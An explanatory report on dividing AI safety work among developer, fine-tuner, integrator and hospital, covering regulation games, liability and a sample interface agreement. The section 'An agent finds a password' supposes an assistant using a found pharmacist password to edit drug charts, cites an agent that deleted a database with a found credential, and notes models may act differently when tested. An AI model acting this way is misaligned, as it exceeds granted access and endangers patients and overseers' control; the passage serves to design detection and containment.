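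With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by almost a quarter if the floor is just above 0.375. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing. A strict rule for the specialist alone raises safety, but it leaves the specialist with no profit and gives the developer the largest profit in the table.

The rule for both companies doubles the safety level and raises both profits. The companies can't achieve this with a promise, because the specialist moves last. If the developer invested 0.5 without the rule, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125. The developer can foresee this, so it doesn't invest the extra amount. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device" because it lets each company rely on the other to do its part.

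The researchers proved that in every game of this simple kind, unless one company takes all the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist backfires and a slightly stricter rule on both companies benefits both. Backfiring still occurs when the companies invest in performance as well as safety, as long as investing in one does not make the other too expensive. The researchers also solved 49,686 games and found backfiring under all three methods they tried for bargaining over the revenue.

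The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work in July 2026. Yildirim (2026) covered it in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, a headline that is broader than the result. In the game, weak rules can backfire when they fall only or mainly on the specialist, but a weak rule for the developer alone does not. In Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer explained that the game does not measure any existing law or show whether governments should use liability, audits or taxes. The EU's AI Act places duties on both developers and specialists, but the game can't show whether those duties are strict enough to avoid the problem.

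### The same question with competing companies

Laufer and colleagues acknowledged that they had mostly studied a single specialist with no competitors. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studied one developer with several competing customers and found no backfiring.

In Tsoy's game, the developer first invests in safety training, which benefits every customer, and then negotiates a fee with each one separately. The customers add safety training of their own and compete for consumers. They bear the cost of accidents, but the developer still has a reason to invest because it can charge more for a safer model.

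Each customer has a target level of safety and adds whatever the developer has not already supplied. If the regulator sets a minimum below that target, nobody changes anything. If the minimum is above the target, the customers do more, and the developer does at least as much as before.

Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier game's simpler costs and lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. The order of moves probably matters too. In Laufer's game, the companies fix their revenue shares before they invest, so the developer can cut its work without losing its share. In Tsoy's, the developer negotiates after investing, when the customers can see what they are buying. This suggests that an integrator should make part of its payment depend on the safety of the version it receives, although a small customer may not be able to get such terms.

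In Tsoy's game, the developer may still invest too little in safety. Its customers would gain by jointly paying for more safety training, but each negotiates alone and the developer receives only part of the benefit it creates. Competition, however, generally leads the customers to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. Making the developer liable for accidents leads to similar results.

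Both games assume that the regulator can measure safety and enforce its rule. In practice, when safety tests disagree, a company could nominally comply by choosing the most favourable one. Neither paper tests its predictions on data from real companies. Few safety evaluations have been published for AI agents built on another company's model. This is consistent with the agents' makers relying on the model's developer for safety, but it is weak evidence.

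### Reputation, market power and bankruptcy

Reputation and repeated dealing can make companies more careful than these games predict. If the clinic pays 12 for a check each month, the integrator saves 10 the first time it skips one. But if the clinic finds out and ends the arrangement, the integrator loses a profit of 2 in every later month, which cancels the gain after five months. The prospect of this loss deters the integrator only if the clinic can find out about skipped checks. Similarly, a bad product damages a developer's reputation only if the public knows whose model is inside.

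Market power can make the problem worse. In the game that Laufer and colleagues analysed, a floor backfires only between 0.45 and 0.5 if the developer takes 20% of the revenue. If it takes 80%, the range starts at about 0.3. The concentration that Cen and colleagues measured is therefore a reason to take the effect seriously, although they did not measure how companies share revenue. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) finds that policies promoting price competition among a developer's customers lead the developer to charge less for fine-tuning, but a lower price doesn't by itself make anyone test the fine-tuned model.

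Some harms are too large for the responsible company to pay for. If an integrator has only 50, it can't lose more than 50, even if the law makes it liable for a loss of 100. The check then costs it 10 and saves it only 8, so it doesn't check.

Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer with money at stake can set safety standards or refuse cover. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of frontier AI, predicts that insurers will guarantee a minimum level of safety, not the efficient level. For harms that no insurer will cover, a government may have to require safety checks before release.

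Courts may also be unable to determine who caused a loss. Hilbert points to the US "superfund" system for cleaning up pollution, in which each contributor pays a share unless it can show that it should not. A similar rule for AI would reward companies that kept good test records. He also considers compensation funds like the one for vaccine injuries, which pays about 60% of its awards through settlements without a finding that the vaccine caused the injury. Such a fund helps victims sooner, but if every company contributes the same amount, none saves money by running a check.

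Jurors may not divide losses as lawmakers expect. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) found that mock jurors shifted some of the blame from a generative AI system to the person using it. If each defendant pays only its own share and the user has no money, the victim bears the user's share. The shift also weakens companies' incentives to do safety work. If jurors put 40% of the blame on the user, even a company that bore all the remaining loss would save only 9.6 by running the check, so it wouldn't run it.

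The study proposes letting the victim collect the full amount from any negligent company or user. If the user could not pay, the negligent company would again face the whole loss, and the check would again save it 16. Nevada already has this rule for toxic spills, although it generally makes negligent defendants pay only their own shares. The experiment suggests that jurors would rarely invent fault by a wealthy AI company to make sure the victim gets paid, a risk raised as an objection to the proposal. The proposal might slow the release of new products, but the study argues that this is worthwhile if companies invest more in preventing harm.

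## A sample interface agreement for an AI product

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary, which tells the patient's family doctor how the hospital treated the illness and which drugs to continue. Suppose an AI assistant drafts these summaries from patient records, sends them once a doctor has approved them, and books follow-up appointments. It could do serious harm by listing a blood thinner as a current drug when the hospital had stopped it because the patient was bleeding.

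Four parties are involved. The model developer runs the model on its own servers. The fine-tuner uses the developer's fine-tuning service to train that model on old discharge summaries. The integrator holds the account with the developer, builds the assistant and sells it to several hospitals. The hospital, one of those customers, uses the assistant.

The agreement below, including its deadlines, is an illustration, not a legal template. The hospital has a contract only with the integrator, so in practice the parties would attach the same table to several contracts.

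### Who does what

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends assigning each task to parties with enough information and capability to do it, or substantially more than others in the chain. The sample agreement follows this rule but names only one accountable party for each activity. If one party can see a problem and another can act on it, the party that can act is accountable, and the other must send it the information.

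| Activity | Accountable party | Who must help | Evidence handed over | Trigger | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline behaviour tests | Developer | Integrator describes the intended use | Results for each kind of failure, known weaknesses, assumptions of use | New model version | Before the integrator receives it |
| Retest after fine-tuning | Fine-tuner | Developer keeps the original model available | Results before and after, on the same cases | Each round of fine-tuning | Before delivery |
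| Test of the whole product with its tools | Integrator | Fine-tuner helps explain failures; hospital supplies realistic cases and a test copy of its record system | Results, and assumptions for the hospital to confirm | First release; any new tool, data source or model | Before use with patients |
| Retest after a version change | Integrator | Developer gives 60 days' notice and access to both versions; fine-tuner repeats its training and retest | Old and new results side by side | Developer's notice, or an unexplained result in a weekly check | Results reach the hospital 30 days before the switch |
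| Logging | Integrator | Developer labels each response with the model version; hospital keeps the approved summary | Version, instructions, tools used and doctors' corrections | Every summary | Kept for two years; available within 24 hours |
| Misuse detection | Integrator | Developer passes on its alerts; hospital identifies the user | Type and severity of each alert, and the response | Alert from any party | Four hours for serious alerts |
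| Checks on patient outcomes | Hospital | Integrator supplies the relevant logs | Summaries checked, errors and harm found | Monthly sample of 50 summaries; any report of harm | Harm reported to the integrator within 24 hours |
| Search for patterns across hospitals | Integrator | Hospitals record corrections | Number of errors of each type | Three similar corrections in a week | Hospitals warned within two days |
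| Stopping the product | Hospital | Integrator provides a switch that the hospital can use alone | Time, reason and summaries affected | Suspected serious error | 15 minutes from the decision |
| Repair | Integrator | Developer and fine-tuner help reproduce the fault; hospital corrects summaries already sent | Cause, change made and new test results | Confirmed serious error | Workaround in 24 hours; cause in 10 days |
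| Notice to regulators and other hospitals | Integrator | Hospital supplies the facts about patients | Copy of each notice | Serious harm, or a fault that could cause it | Hospitals in 24 hours; regulators by the legal deadline |
| Notice to the model's other customers | Developer | Integrator sends an example without patient details | Warning and list of affected versions | Fault that also occurs without the integrator's prompt | Two working days |

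The hospital may have its own legal duty to report harm, and the agreement can't transfer that duty to the integrator.

### The contested rows

The developer and the integrator could each argue that the other's tests make its own unnecessary. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026), which divides duties for AI systems that infer people's mental states, holds that evidence about a model and validation for a particular use address different questions and cannot replace each other. The developer can measure how often its model invents facts when it summarises a document, but only the integrator can discover that the assistant reads the drug chart an hour before the pharmacist updates it.

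If the integrator does its own fine-tuning, it should keep the row for retesting and name an internal team in it. VDA likewise says of cybersecurity work in cars that companies can manage internal suppliers the same way as external ones.

The developer has to give 60 days' notice of a new version so that the fine-tuner has 15 days to train and retest it, the integrator then has 15 to test the assistant, and the hospital has 30 to study the results and try the new version itself. With only 30 days' notice from the developer, the hospital would receive the results on the day of the switch. An urgent security fix can't wait 60 days, so the integrator would run a short set of tests first and the full set afterwards.

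Schnurr distinguishes between information that a supplier sends unprompted and information that a customer requests. The developer has to send notices of new versions unprompted, because the integrator can't ask about a change it doesn't know about. Requests work better for investigations, since the developer can't know which failure the integrator is studying.

The agreement makes the integrator accountable for detecting misuse because the integrator can block a single user, whereas the developer can only suspend the integrator's whole account. Giving this job to the developer would also be reasonable, since it may notice an attack spread over many customers. The agreement therefore requires the developer to report what it notices to the integrator. The developer can still police its own platform.

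Harm to patients takes up two rows, because only the hospital sees the patients and only the integrator sees corrections from every hospital.

The hospital may stop the assistant without proving that anything is wrong, because an unnecessary stop only means that doctors write their own summaries for a day.

The integrator is accountable for repairs even when the fault lies in the model. It can't retrain the original model, but it can remove the drug list from drafts, return to an older version or change supplier. The hospital should not have to establish whose part failed before repairs start.

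### An unannounced model update

Suppose the developer replaces the model without telling anyone. The integrator normally retests when the developer announces a version change, so it needs another way to find out about this one. If the developer has updated the version label that comes with each response, the integrator's logs will show the change immediately. If it hasn't, the integrator has to rely on its weekly check.

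In this check, the assistant drafts 100 summaries for invented patients whose doctors have stopped a drug. It normally makes the error of listing the drug as current in 1% of drafts, and the integrator investigates if it finds three or more errors. If the update raises the error rate to 5%, the check has an 88% chance of detecting the problem each week. If nothing has changed, the integrator will still investigate in about 8% of weeks, or roughly four times a year.

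If the hospital wrote 50 summaries of this kind a week, two or three would contain the error in the week before the first check. The doctors who approve the drafts would have to catch those.

The weekly check can't detect a change that none of its cases cover. If the new model starts leaving out allergies and every case concerns a stopped drug, the integrator will learn of the fault from doctors' corrections or from an injured patient. The integrator also can't restore the old version unless the developer has kept it.

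### The developer cuts off the integrator

Suppose the developer suspects misuse at one hospital and suspends the integrator's account overnight. Nothing in the table prevents this, but the row on misuse makes it less likely, because the integrator can block the suspected user and show the developer that it has. The hospital can go back to writing its own summaries, but it should rehearse doing so, since newer staff may never have worked without the assistant.

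The suspension also interrupts any investigation under way, because the fine-tuned model is hosted on the developer's servers. The integrator can no longer rerun a faulty summary, and the fine-tuner can no longer compare versions.

With several hospitals waiting, the integrator may want to switch to another developer's model that morning. The agreement forbids this until the integrator has tested the whole product with the new model. The integrator could keep a second model tested and ready, but would then have to run most of its tests twice whenever the product changed.

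The agreement therefore needs another row for suspensions. The developer could promise 30 days' notice, except when the law or an active attack requires it to act immediately. It could also promise to keep the fine-tuned model available for investigations for another 90 days. The integrator could promise to tell hospitals within an hour of losing access. Even then, a developer that mistakenly believed it was under attack could cut off an innocent customer without notice.

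### An agent finds a password

The assistant should read the drug chart but never change it. Suppose it notices that the chart and the doctor's notes disagree, finds a pharmacist's password in a shared document, and uses it to sign in to the pharmacy system and edit the chart to match its draft. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also used a credential it had found in an unrelated file.

The integrator is most likely to catch this when it tests the whole product. The integrator can leave a decoy password in the test copy of the record system, create a similar disagreement and count how often the assistant uses the password. If the assistant never uses it, that is only limited evidence of safety, because the model may behave differently when its input looks like a test.

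Once the assistant is in use, the problem may not be obvious from the logs. The integrator's log may show that the assistant opened the document, but the pharmacy system records only that the pharmacist signed in, so somebody has to compare the two. Switching off the assistant stops it from making further changes, but the hospital must also replace the password and check every edit made with it.

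The table doesn't make anyone accountable for where the hospital keeps its passwords or what each one permits. The hospital should also agree to give the assistant its own read-only login and keep other credentials out of its reach. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), from a coalition of US healthcare organisations, advises hospitals to document each agent's identity, permissions and normal behaviour. With such a record, a security team could see that the assistant had no reason to open the document. The pharmacy system's supplier isn't a party to the agreement, so if the hospital wants to be able to undo changes to a drug chart, it has to arrange that with the supplier separately.

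### The same product with downloaded weights

Suppose the integrator instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers. The developer can no longer change the model without the integrator's knowledge or cut the integrator off, so the first two events can't happen in the same way. The integrator's logs also become more complete. But the developer no longer has a contract with any of the other parties, and its licence probably doesn't require it to do any of the work in the table.

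| Activity | What the parties lose | Who could take it on |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline behaviour tests | Any right to test results from the developer | The fine-tuner, or a testing body that several hospitals pay for |
| Retest after a version change | Notice of new versions, though nobody forces the integrator to adopt them | The integrator, which decides when to change |
| Misuse detection | The developer's alerts about attacks on other customers | The integrator, with its own classifiers |
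| Repair | The developer's help in reproducing a fault and retraining the original model | The fine-tuner, for faults that further training can fix |
| Notice to the model's other users | A company with a list of those users | The website that distributes the weights, for users who register |

The baseline tests are the easiest to reassign. The fine-tuner already has to test the original model for comparison, and it can keep a copy of that model for as long as it likes. The fine-tuner would need to add tests for dangers the developer would otherwise have looked for.

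Warnings to other users are much harder to replace. A website could let people subscribe to warnings about a model and everything built from it, but the warnings wouldn't reach users who didn't subscribe or who got their copy elsewhere. A company could also sell tested versions, warnings and repairs for an open-weight model. The integrator would then have a supplier that could sign the agreement, but would have to pay for a model it could otherwise use for free. A cloud host could do the same, although the integrator would again depend on a company that could change or withdraw the model.

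### Published templates

Companies usually keep negotiated contracts confidential, and no signed agreement that divides an AI product's safety work among four such parties appears to be public. Several organisations have published templates that cover part of what such an agreement would include.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample clauses for hospitals and AI vendors are the closest match to the sample agreement in this section. The vendor must let the hospital try each update in a test environment, and the hospital may delay or reject it. The vendor must also support rolling back to the previous version and report a serious drop in performance within 48 hours. The council warns that updates often reset a customer's settings to the vendor's defaults, so the hospital has to check its settings after every update. It would be sensible to add that check to the agreement in this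 section.

However, the template treats the vendor as a single company. It requires the vendor to list the models it uses and pass security and privacy requirements on to its subcontractors, but sets no separate duties for a model developer or fine-tuner. Its responsibility matrix makes hospital staff accountable in nearly every row, often two in the same row. The vendor is accountable only for threat modelling (working out how somebody might attack the system), and shares that duty with hospital staff.

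The guide also recommends that vendors give at least 12 to 18 months' notice before retiring a product. Anthropic guarantees only 60 days' notice before it retires a model, so an integrator that builds on Claude could be promising far more notice than it receives. The integrator could then keep its promise only by moving the product to another model and testing it again.

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has drafted a clause that separates the roles more carefully. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the first draft, in March 2026, made a contractor responsible for every AI provider in its supply chain. The June draft instead distinguished developers, system operators, integrators and service providers, and gave each role its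 own terms to pass down the chain.

| | Health Sector Coordinating Council | GSA's June draft | Sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Hospital and vendor | Government and contractor, with terms for four supply chain roles | Developer, fine-tuner, integrator and hospital |
| Notice of a planned change | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days from the developer, 30 for the hospital |
| Report of an incident | 2 hours if critical, otherwise 24 | 72 hours, then daily updates | 24 hours for harm to a patient |

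GSA issued the final clause ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October with some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The final version gives the buyer notice of a model change, access to the new model and the right to run its own tests (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). The sample agreement's row on version changes combines the same three terms, which the government has now put into a real contract clause.

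European buyers also have templates. The European Commission (2025) has drafted clauses for public bodies that buy high-risk AI, though it calls them a working document and not its official position. The *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) from SCL, a British society for technology law, cover a provider's own suppliers and the events that justify suspending or ending a contract.

### Developers with thousands of customers

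A large developer will not negotiate a table like this with every integrator. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin makes a similar point in defence of standard contracts, arguing that critics may overlook how hard it would be to negotiate many separate agreements in a supply chain that keeps changing.

But the developer's duties are almost the same for every customer, so it can publish test results, known weaknesses and assumptions of use once for each version, and send everyone the same notice of a change. Only the other three parties would need to negotiate individually. Schnurr similarly recommends publishing general information and sharing sensitive details privately. He suggests that a trusted third party could verify information too sensitive to give to customers, and that each company should deal mainly with its direct suppliers and customers. Otherwise, he warns, broad requests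 could overwhelm a supplier that has many customers and delay legitimate requests.

Getting a developer to offer such terms at all is harder. Zava advises private companies to copy the structure of GSA's clause without assuming they have GSA's bargaining power. Even GSA's contractors may struggle. Pullin and colleagues point out that the June draft required contractors to ensure compliance by AI providers that might have no contract with the government and might not know they were supporting a government contract. Hospitals buying as a group would have more influence than one integrator, but probably still much less than the federal government.

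### Deployers too small to test

England already requires both the developer of a digital health product and the organisation that adopts it to assess the product's risks, under NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. The developer can reuse its assessment for every customer, but each adopter has to assess its own use of the product.

Most adopters could not show that this had happened. Oskrochi (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations about the digital tools they used, not only those with AI. Only 17.3% of the tools with usable data had documents for both assessments, and 70.1% had neither. A missing document leaves no evidence that anyone examined the tool, though someone may have done so and the tool may be safe.

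A follow-up study helps explain the result. NHS trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers, according to BMJ Group, and Oskrochi had found an average of 107 tools in each trust. That is about 82 tools per officer, or less than three working days a year for each tool. The actual time was probably shorter, since many officers did this work alongside other jobs.

The sample agreement requires less of the hospital, which supplies test cases but doesn't have to run them. If checking one summary takes ten minutes, the monthly sample of 50 takes a little over eight hours. That is manageable for one product but not for a hundred, so a hospital should reserve such checks for products that can seriously hurt patients. The follow-up study proposes combining central assessment with local risk management. A central body could examine the integrator's tests once for all hospitals,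 and each hospital would then confirm the assumptions about its own staff and systems.

This only partly answers the objection, because nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance with the English standards, even though they are legal requirements. A private agreement would have the same weakness if the integrator never asked for the hospital's monthly results.

### Behaviour that is hard to specify

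The parties can specify error rates for particular tasks, though nobody can specify everything a language model might do the way a carmaker can specify how quickly a brake must respond. If the assistant handles a stopped drug correctly in each of 300 independent drafts, the parties can be about 95% confident that its error rate on similar cases is below 1%. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample clause on accuracy leaves the required figure and the measurement method blank, so each hospital and vendor would have to agree on them.

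Those 300 drafts don't show what the assistant will do when it finds a password, or whether it behaves differently when a task looks like a test. The objection is largely right about such behaviour. In these cases the agreement should restrict what the assistant can access, because the parties can verify that a login is read-only much more easily than they can verify that a model won't misuse broader access.

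### Paperwork in place of safety work

The hardest objection to answer is that the parties may fill in the table and do little else. The council's guide is more than 100 pages long and calls for assessments, plans, reports and sign-offs at every stage. A hospital could collect all of them and still miss that its assistant keeps putting stopped drugs back on the list. The integrator might satisfy every row with easy test cases, and the hospital might not know enough to object.

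The hospital can ask for evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work. The integrator could hand over the drafts from its tests instead of a summary of the results, and the hospital could choose ten cases and ask to see them rerun. Staff could time themselves switching the assistant off and writing a day's summaries by hand.

The hospital could also give its doctors 20 drafts about invented patients, each with a serious mistake, and count how many they approve. If the doctors approve most of the drafts, the developer's assumption that a doctor checks every summary is false, even if they sign every one.
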